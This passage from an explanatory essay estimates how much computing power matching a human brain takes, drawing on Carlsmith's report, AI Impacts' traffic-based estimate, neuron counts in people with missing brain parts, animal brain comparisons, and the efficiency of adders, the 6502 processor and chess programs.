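He tries the same method on the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them. For his middle estimate, he assumes that matching a person at this task would take 100 times as much computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s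 by the whole-brain percentages gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". He compares asking what share of the visual cortex a picture-sorting program replaces to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may have no true answer, because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning.

### What 20 watts can erase

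The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one. This lowers the computer's entropy, roughly the number of states it could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to gain at least as much. The computer therefore has to give off heat. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the minimum for each bit:

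energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase no more than 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

The limit on bit erasures also limits FLOP/s, because an ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and gives back one, erasing at least one number's worth of bits. If the numbers have eight bits each, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Current circuit designs erase many more bits per operation. The most efficient multiplier that Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report mentions erases 512 bits to multiply two eight-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

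A limit on how much information the brain can erase doesn't settle how much computing power matching it could require. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and a long computation can erase very little. For example, factoring the product of two primes loses no information, because each product has only one such pair of factors, but it can take an enormous number of FLOP when the primes are large. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation with very few erasures if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards.

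The better argument for a ceiling is that the brain shows little sign of avoiding erasures to save energy. A typical spike in the cortex gives off 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, though it seems to carry very little information. A machine designed to avoid erasures would be unlikely to use so much energy on a single pulse. Several physicists told Carlsmith they were confident that the FLOP/s needed are well below the number of bits the brain can erase each second. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, was less sure and thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible.

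### Traffic between neurons

The communication method starts from the movement of information, which slowed CerebroSim more than arithmetic did. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the unit of measurement is traversed edges per second (TEPS). It comes from a test in which a computer searches a huge random network of points and links, and the score is the number of links it follows each second. A brain cannot take the test, but a spike crossing a synapse is a bit like a computer following a link. The calculation for the brain is:

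(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared this with the record at the time, 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, set by the supercomputer Sequoia. She concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

The comparison counts a spike as following one link and leaves out any communication inside a neuron. A point in the test network also has only 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the work of searching a network depends mainly on the total number of links.

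AI Impacts converted TEPS into FLOP/s using eight leading supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is the weakest step, because the ratio reflects how companies build supercomputers. AI Impacts itself quotes an Intel director who said that vendors had made floating-point arithmetic so fast that it was almost irrelevant for predicting a machine's performance across its full range of uses. If supercomputers have far more arithmetic than they can use, applying their ratio to the brain inflates the estimate. Paul Christiano made a rougher comparison with a single V100, a GPU that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought the brain's capacity for communication looked similar to the chip's or lower, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

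AI Impacts' estimate and Carlsmith's main estimate both begin by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, and Carlsmith took his firing rates partly from AI Impacts. The two are therefore not independent, although AI Impacts describes its estimate as relatively independent of earlier ones that counted computation. If neurons fire ten times as often as assumed, both estimates are ten times too low.

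### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what a brain does, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments. His background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

El Capitan's 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s is 1,700 times Carlsmith's central figure and 17 times the top of his main range, but it would be about 600 times too slow if the true requirement were 10^21 FLOP/s. So on his best guess, El Capitan does enough arithmetic per second to match a brain, although a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough links.

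None of the four methods finds the minimum computing power needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may differ from how the brain or current AI systems do it. Even if the brain's method takes 10^21 FLOP/s, a different method might do the same work with far less.

### Seven layers for one neuron

Several of the estimates that Carlsmith collected are as high as 10^21. One counts the proteins in the brain's cells as processors, another counts states of the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape, and a third counts possible computations in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Experts tend to differ over where to start: some start with simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that these leave out something important, while others start with the cell's full complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be ignored. Neither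 side can easily provide the evidence the other wants, because nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs in a living animal.

The Hebrew University study mentioned earlier offers the most concrete evidence for a high number. David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. In the 2020 version that Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report discusses, a good match took a seven-layer network. For each millisecond, the first layer does about 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions, and the other six layers together do about 3.4 million of each. That is roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

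Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect on the cell depends on the voltage already there. When the team removed its contribution from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith finds this interesting but does not give it much weight. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might work, since they only found one that does. They also required very exact timing, and nobody knows whether the brain relies on it. Earlier researchers had used far simpler networks on similar targets. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a network with just two layers to explain 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model. That is a lower standard of accuracy, and it may or may not be good enough.

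Beniaguev and colleagues also suggested testing how much a neuron can do by teaching a real one a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Carlsmith says that if the neuron succeeded, this would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal. Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### How much dendrites could add

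Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they can also produce spikes of their own. One study of living animals recorded five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies. The combined effect of two signals on one branch can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to think modeling dendrites adds only a limited amount of computation. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each input takes one FLOP, and that working out the response to the total takes another ten. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its own 100 inputs and responds to the result before passing it on. The ten branches take 1,100 FLOP and the cell body takes 20 to combine them, or 1,120 in total. This is 11%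 more computation, and it lets the neuron do more interesting things. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the computation rises only about elevenfold.

In his Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It compares the branches with a model that processes every input at every time step, but his own estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one FLOP per spike, 1,000 synapses each receiving one spike a second need an average of one FLOP per millisecond. If the program also had to calculate the response of 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, the total could be 100 or 1,000 times higher. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing it takes to model when neurons fire. Several experts told him that modelling a handful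 of branches per neuron would probably be enough.

### Glia and chemical signals

Glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, mostly support the neurons, but some also seem to help process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes keep track of evidence that the fish's efforts are failing, and then cause it to change its behaviour. A brain model without glia might therefore leave out something important.

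Including glia would not necessarily require much more computing. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each glial cell took as much computing as a neuron, the total would only double. According to one estimate, a cell that isn't a neuron uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron does. This makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing, although one astrocyte, a type of glial cell, can be in contact with around two million synapses.

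Neurons also release neuropeptides, the small proteins missing from simulations of the worm, which drift through the fluid between cells and can change how whole circuits behave. But a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of them, and each packet affects many nearby cells. A program could therefore save computation by updating the signal rarely and sharing the result among thousands of neurons. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, cautions against treating slow processes separately, because they interact with fast ones in a real nervous system. If a model had to update every slow chemical as often as it updates voltages, the saving would disappear.

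The argument for a low computing requirement is weaker for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell to another. They act continuously, so a model might have to update each one every millisecond. One electrical synapse would then need as much computing as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith still expects them to add little to the total, mainly because they seem to be much rarer than chemical synapses and neuroscientists don't treat them as central.

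### Copying a part or doing its job

Most of the very high figures are estimates of the computing needed to predict what a cell will do, which can be much greater than the computing needed to do the cell's job. Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report illustrates the difference with the V100 chip. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might estimate its computing power by counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With about 2 × 10^10 transistors and about 10^9 ticks a second, that comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because one arithmetic operation takes thousands of transistors.

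Programmers have had the same experience with a real chip. They simulated each transistor in the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran at about a million ticks a second. On a computer running at about a billion ticks a second, the simulated chip ran at only a thousand.

A neuron's full behaviour probably also includes a lot that its job doesn't require. An exact copy has to reproduce the timing of every spike and the voltage between spikes, for any pattern of input. If the receiving cells respond only to the average spike rate, most of that precision is unnecessary. Neurons are also unreliable, and the brain seems to make up for this by using many of them to represent the same thing. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. Because a computer's parts rarely make errors, it might be able to store those variables without simulating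 each neuron.

One neuron in locusts helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think that the currents in its dendrites and cell body compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A detailed simulation would track those currents moment by moment, while a simpler program could do the three operations directly.

The networks that predict retinal spikes show how large the difference might be. The one for the salamander retina would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to a 50 × 50 pixel image. EfficientNet-B2 needs about half as much to name the main object in ten much larger colour images a second, which is a harder job and presumably includes some of the same edge-finding. The comparison is loose, because the retina also does things that an image classifier doesn't, but it suggests that much of the salamander network's computation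 goes into matching the exact spikes.

Simplifying a model of a circuit can also go wrong if nobody knows everything the circuit does. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles, and fairly simple neuron models can reproduce the rhythm. Marder points out that the real circuit also moves smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most of the models can't do. Somebody who thought the circuit only kept a rhythm would have left out the parts that make these transitions possible. For most circuits in the brain, nobody knows what they need to do, so it's hard to say how much of their behaviour a machine could do without.

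## Does human intelligence depend on having 86 billion neurons?

Researchers can study whether a brain needs all of its neurons, because healthy people differ in how many they have and some people are missing large parts of their brains.

### A count from four brains

*Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) reported the first direct count of the neurons in whole human brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel led the work. The four brains, from men aged 50 to 71 who had no cognitive impairment when they died, had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Until then, most scientists had used a figure of 100 billion, which had no clear source.

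Some parts of the brain have far more neurons per gram than others, so a count based on a few thin slices can mislead. For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead ground up the tissue in detergent, which breaks the cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counted those in a few tiny samples, and scaled up to the full volume. They then used an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

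The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objects that four brains are too few to support such an exact figure. The 8.1 billion describes how much the four differed from one another. The 95% confidence interval for the average man is wider:

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13, or 73 to 99 billion

The multiplier of 3.182 comes from the statistics of very small samples. A second team used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely cannot explain the difference. Weight doesn't seem to predict the count, although the men's brains were heavier. Among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. The two groups also differed in age and sex, and the laboratories may have made different errors.

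None of these nine people had a cognitive impairment. By Goriely's reconstruction of the individual counts, seven of them had fewer than 86 billion neurons, including one with only 62 billion. So 86 billion is a rough average for men, and a healthy person can have considerably fewer. The uncertainty hardly affects the computing power needed to simulate a brain, because 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two.

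### Life without a cerebellum

According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the head and makes up only 10% of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that people usually associate with thinking, has about 16 billion. This number is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

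A few people are born with little or no cerebellum (cerebellar agenesis). Live Science's *Extraordinary Brain* describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with nausea, where a scan found that she had no cerebellum. She had been dizzy all her life, didn't walk until she was four and never walked steadily, though her life before the scan was supposedly normal. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years* quotes her doctors, who report that she never ran or jumped, spoke unintelligibly until she was six and did not go to school.

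Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call it a "neuromyth" that people can live unimpaired without a cerebellum. They say that in every well-studied case the person had trouble with both movement and thinking, such as slurred speech, delayed language or poor results at school. Severity varies a lot. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who each had only a small remnant of the cerebellum. His cognitive impairment was severe, while hers was mild.

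*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) includes a survey of milder cases. One was a 22-year-old man who had poor coordination but typical mental development. Other patients had difficulty with planning, attention, visual memory or understanding speech. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that some people score normally because psychologists designed most of the tests around what the cerebrum does. These people may still learn more slowly, or be less fluent, than they otherwise would have.

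Costanzo and colleagues also followed a girl with part of her cerebellum missing from age five to fifteen. At five, she had a mild intellectual impairment and problems with language and memory. Her verbal memory had declined by eleven, and by fifteen she was coping much worse with everyday life. Her cortex had also folded abnormally and she had rare gene variants, so the missing cerebellum may not be the only cause of her difficulties. The surviving adults may be unusually mild cases, since many people with the condition die young.

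A person with no cerebellum has about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the normal total, if the rest of the brain has the usual number. Nobody has counted the neurons in such a person. Some of these people talk, and a few have no recorded intellectual disability, so human thought can't require all 86 billion. The missing neurons clearly matter, though. Fiez and Stoodley think the cerebellum makes thought and speech faster, smoother and easier to learn, much as it does for movement.

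### Living with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe epilepsy. In this operation, called a hemispherectomy, the patient loses about half of the cortex but keeps the cerebellum. Fiez and Stoodley note that language can survive remarkably well if a child loses the left hemisphere early, even though language normally depends mostly on that hemisphere.

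*Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes four adults with one intact hemisphere whose general cognition was strikingly good, although they varied in how well they handled social and emotional information. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* reports largely normal visual perception in nine children who had lost anything from a small area of cortex to a whole hemisphere. Adults can sometimes recover well too. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who had lost the use of nearly a whole hemisphere after a stroke. Six years later he was functioning well, and the networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than those of 20 healthy people.

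These groups are small, and people who can take part in a brain-scanning study have probably recovered better than most. But they still show that a person can think well with roughly 8 billion cortical neurons, assuming half of the usual 16 billion remain.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The total number of neurons does not determine intelligence, or elephants would be far cleverer than people. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk with no bones or joints takes a lot of processing. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons. The team dissected half the brain of one animal and doubled the result.

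Whales once looked like a stronger counterexample, because they seemed to have more neurons in the cortex. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons there, almost twice its figure for humans. The researchers used stereology: they counted about 200 neurons in small sampled volumes of tissue from each of ten whales, then scaled up.

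Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues now think that such estimates are several times too high. Stereology had given 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, but they dissolved half of one minke whale's brain and put the whole cortex at 3.2 billion. They attribute the earlier result to sparse sampling, because they calculate that the average sampled volume contained less than one neuron. They also predict about 3 billion for pilot whales, although they did not count the neurons in one.

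Their count of the other cells in the minke cortex roughly agrees with the earlier study, which makes a general failure of the method unlikely but doesn't rule out a problem with the antibody. If 9.6 billion neurons had gone unmarked, they would have made up only about 7% of the cells the team classed as non-neuronal, and nobody would have noticed. The new figure does fit the pattern in related animals such as giraffes, and it has persuaded some of Herculano-Houzel's critics. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues had cited the high whale counts against her but withdrew that argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025).

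Birds are better evidence that a small brain can do a lot. In one test of self-control, an animal has to reach food through the open end of a clear tube instead of pecking or grabbing at the wall. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. Jackdaws did better than gorillas. One task doesn't show that jackdaws are cleverer than gorillas, but crows and parrots also use tools. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares ravens with apes on a wider range of abilities.

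Part of the explanation is that birds have small, tightly packed neurons. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that some of them have as many neurons as certain primates in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals. A rhesus monkey has 1.7 billion cortical neurons, about a tenth of the human number. So birds are evidence against judging intelligence by brain size, but they fit fairly well with the idea that the number of neurons in the right region matters.

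### The case for counting cortical neurons

Herculano-Houzel defends that idea. She argues that the best anatomical guide to a species' cognitive ability is the number of neurons in its cortex, or in the pallium for birds, whatever the size of its brain or body. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include her, give these figures:

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
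| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Gorilla | 574 | 8 to 9 (estimate) |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

Humans have the most neurons in the cortex, followed by the other great apes, as most people would expect. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the cortex gains more of them, so a large cortex has fewer neurons than its weight suggests. This mostly doesn't happen in primates, so a human cortex can have three times as many neurons as an elephant's at half the weight.

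The elephant is weaker evidence for the theory than it might seem. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, a measure that would rank elephants far above people. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues emphasised the cortex alone and attributed the extra neurons in the cerebellum to movement and the senses. That may well be right, but they had to adjust the theory to fit the elephant. The theory also uses neuron counts to predict that a minke whale ranks between monkeys and great apes, and that a giraffe is about as capable as a rhesus monkey. Nobody has confirmed the prediction about minke whales by testing them.

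Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts have some connection with cognition but call them "noisy" predictors. Their dispute with Herculano-Houzel began when she used estimated counts to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key mental abilities with monkeys and apes. They know of only one study that combined measured neuron numbers with statistics that account for how species are related. It found that birds with more neurons more often invent new ways of feeding, but it also linked this inventiveness to the number of neurons relative to body size.

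Body size makes the comparison harder to interpret. It accounts for about 80% of the variation among mammals, and about 90% among primates, in the number of neurons in the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex. Some of the extra neurons in a large animal may therefore serve its body and senses. Comparisons within a species avoid much of this problem, but their results conflict. Guppies bred for bigger brains did better on cognitive tests, while mice with more neurons did not. In humans, studies using indirect measures suggest a moderate effect that differs between men and women.

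The hemispherectomy cases are even harder to reconcile with a strict version of the theory. Someone with one hemisphere has about as many cortical neurons as a gorilla and can hold a conversation. The difference in ability must come largely from how the neurons connect and what they have learned. Herculano-Houzel could reply that her theory compares typical members of species, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues say that their ranking assumes similar wiring. They also point out that minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer places to receive signals than giraffe neurons, so two brains with the same number of neurons may not be equally powerful.

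Markus Diesmann, who works on the planned brain simulation on JUPITER, says in Tangermann's article about the project that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. This is a good reason not to expect human thought from a worm's 302 neurons, however cleverly they were arranged, and larger AI models have often gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. But we can't tell from his claim where the important thresholds are.

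### From brains to machines

A sceptic could say instead that human intelligence needs something like the cortex's 16 billion neurons. This would be easier to defend, although the hemispherectomy cases suggest that about half as many can be enough. The simulation problem would also mostly remain. Even if leaving out the other neurons made the Digital Brain five times faster, it would still take at least 13 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

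The lower figure still comes only from brains, so converting it into a number of machine parts requires a further argument. A species with more cortical neurons than another usually also has a larger body, and its cells may differ in size and wiring. Comparisons between animals can't fully separate the effect of neuron count from the effects of these differences. An engineer can change the number of parts, their speed and their connections independently, and can give a machine far more training than any animal gets.

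Evolution has produced intelligence with more than one brain design. Crows and parrots solve difficult problems without the six-layered cortex that mammals have, using smaller neurons packed into a brain light enough for a bird to carry in flight.

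## Why can a few hundred logic gates do work that takes a brain vast numbers of neurons?

Crows and people both think with neurons, but computers are built from very different parts and need surprisingly few of them for some jobs. Addition is the easiest example to check because the circuit is small enough to describe in full.

### Adding with 320 gates

Computers store numbers in binary, where each digit is a bit and the columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Adding two binary numbers is much like adding decimal numbers on paper. You start at the right, write a digit for each column, and carry a 1 to the next column when necessary. Each column therefore has three bits to add, one from each number (A and B) and one carried from the column before (C).

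Three kinds of gate are enough. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both are, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Five gates handle a column:

1. A XOR B gives P.
2. P XOR C gives the digit to write down.
3. A AND B gives Q.
4. P AND C gives R.
5. Q OR R gives the digit to carry.

If all three bits are 1, then P is 0, the digit to write down is 1, Q is 1, R is 0 and the digit to carry is 1. The answer is 11, which is binary for three.

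A chain of 64 such circuits has 320 gates and can add any two 19-digit numbers. In the worst case, a carry passes through every column, going through three gates in the first and two in each of the other 63, or 129 gates in a row. If each gate takes ten trillionths of a second, the sum is ready in about 1.3 billionths of a second. Engineers can shorten this by adding gates that work out the carries in advance. In 1996, Samuel Naffziger of Hewlett-Packard presented a 64-bit adder that took less than a billionth of a second, even with the larger transistors of the time.

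Someone adding the same numbers on paper at one column a second would take 19 seconds, about 15 billion times as long. People may be slower than that, since Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that they do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second. Someone working without paper would also have to remember 38 digits.

People also make mistakes. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873. An error made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

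Most of a person's brain is doing something else during a sum, so it would be unfair to compare the 320 gates with all 86 billion neurons. Individual neurons can also be quite capable. The locust neuron described earlier seems to do three mathematical operations by itself, which is more than any single gate can do.

### A processor with 3,510 transistors

An adder does only one thing, but a machine that can follow any program doesn't need many more parts. The 6502, the 1970s processor mentioned earlier, ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's home video game console. A volunteer project called Visual6502 removed the Atari chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced all the connections. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, report that the chip has 3,510 transistors.

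The processor repeats one short cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, such as "add these two stored numbers", and switches on the circuits that carry it out. It then stores the result and reads the next instruction. The instructions come from memory, so the same transistors can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, depending on which program is stored there.

The 3,510 transistors make up only the console's processor. The memory and the chip that produces the picture are separate. Jonas and Kording simulated the games only as they started up, because the simulation was too slow to play them and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. But people played these games on the real chip, so a few thousand transistors can direct a lot of varied behaviour if they have a program to follow. Jonas and Kording think the processor is closer in size and specialisation to the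 worm *C. elegans* than to a mouse.

### Slow neurons are only part of the reason

A neuron can produce at most about 1,000 spikes a second, and most produce far fewer. The 6502 ran at about a million ticks a second, and modern processors run at billions. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a speed of 800 GHz for transistors, but that is for a single transistor. A processor's clock has to run much more slowly, because in each tick a signal may pass through a long row of gates, as the carry does in the adder.

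If someone could wire neurons into an adder, with each neuron doing the job of a gate in one millisecond, the 129 steps would take 0.13 seconds. This is 100 million times slower than the electronic version but about 150 times faster than a person with a pencil. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the time it takes to read and write the digits, but it suggests that people add slowly partly because their brains don't contain such a circuit, or can't use one for sums.

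*Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) points out that a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add better and faster than a human mind. Cogwheels are slow, but these could outperform the mind because their shape carried out the procedure for addition and nothing else.

### Exact signals

A logic gate treats any voltage near the high level as a 1 and any voltage near the low level as a 0, and outputs a clean 1 or 0, so small disturbances disappear at each step instead of building up. Neurons are noisier, and even a small chance of error at each step makes a long calculation unreliable. If each column of the 64-bit adder had a 1% chance of going wrong, the answer would be right only 53% of the time (0.99^64).

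Extra parts can fix this. With three copies of each column and a majority vote, a column fails only when at least two copies do. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.03%, and the whole answer is right 98% of the time. This takes three times as many gates, plus more to count the votes. The brain's redundancy seems to serve the same purpose, and a machine with reliable parts can mostly do without it.

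Using so few parts makes the machine more vulnerable to damage than a brain. A person can lose half the cortex and still hold a conversation, but losing one transistor can stop a processor from running a program. Jonas and Kording disabled a simulated processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors (44%) stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect on whether the games started, and each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games.

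### One circuit, used again and again

The 320-gate adder has a separate five-gate circuit for each of its 64 columns, but one such circuit is enough. It can add the first column, store the carry, add the second column, and so on through all 64. This takes longer and requires somewhere to keep the digits, but it gives the same answer with a sixty-fourth of the gates. The 6502's adder was a compromise that handled eight bits at once, so a 64-bit sum took eight rounds.

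Brains reuse their circuits much less than computers do, at least for seeing. The retina has about 100 million neurons, and Moravec describes dozens of them at each of a million points in the image, all checking at the same time for an edge or some movement. A computer can use one circuit for every point in turn. Moravec estimates that matching the retina takes a billion calculations a second, so a single arithmetic circuit could keep up if it finished one calculation every billionth of a second. The neural networks that predict the retina's actual spikes would need 10,000 to 100,000 such circuits, still far fewer than the retina's 100 million neurons.

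Reusing a circuit requires reliable memory. The circuit has to store each result, do something else, and then retrieve exactly the same bits. Computers do this by giving every storage location a number, called an address. People can't remember digits as reliably, so they use paper or an abacus.

Keeping memory apart from the circuits that do the work suits arithmetic, but it can be a poor arrangement for imitating a brain, because data have to travel between the two. This left CerebroSim's processors idle most of the time. A brain has less to fetch because it stores much of what it knows in the synapses that use it.

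### A brain that evolved for other work

Moravec argues that people do arithmetic with abilities that evolved for other purposes. They recognise written digits as their ancestors recognised berries, and learn to multiply as their ancestors learned to cook or make tents. Arithmetic tolerates less error than gathering food did, because a single missed digit ruins the answer. Someone doing sums must also ignore the noise down the hall and the feel of the chair, although noticing such things once helped people to survive. He thinks the difficulty lies more in suppressing most of the brain's activity than in doing the sum, which takes only a small amount of that activity.

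This explanation is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. It fits the cogwheel example and allows for cases where the rest of the brain helps. In long division, for example, people guess the next digit from a sense of proportion, while a mechanical calculator has to subtract repeatedly. People also use their ability to see shapes and symmetries to find proofs in geometry.

### Chess

Addition may seem too easy a case because it has a fixed procedure. Chess has simple rules but no practical procedure for winning, and people long treated it as a test of intelligence. IBM's computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, but an upgraded version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

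Deep Blue won mainly by brute force, reusing the same few operations to examine enormous numbers of possible continuations. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made only for chess. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would have needed 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the chess chips. For any other job, he rated the machine at about 1,000 MIPS, or 3,000 times less.

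Moravec also tried to use the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought a great player could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If a machine with a thousandth of Deep Blue's power had played as well, he could have fitted that result to his estimate equally well by assuming a lower efficiency.

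Something like that soon happened. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2898, world-champion level. The rating is not very precise, because it comes from one short event against players well below that level. Still, phones then had far less than 3 million MIPS, so better software must have made up most of the difference.

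The gap has widened since. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, say version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. It can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful machines. Users on the Lichess chess forum report 17 to 19 million a second on two laptops. A human player can consider perhaps a few. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo rating points in tests against version 18, and a 44-point lead corresponds to scoring about 56% against the older program.

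Chess is therefore a good example of a demanding mental task that a machine can do with far less than the brain's estimated computing power. The machine still uses far more than a few hundred gates, since even a laptop's processor has billions of transistors.

### Seeing and moving

Computers' success at arithmetic and chess did not extend to seeing and handling objects. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose programs could reason roughly as well as first-year university students. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Nearly two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but Moravec wrote that robotics could produce only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

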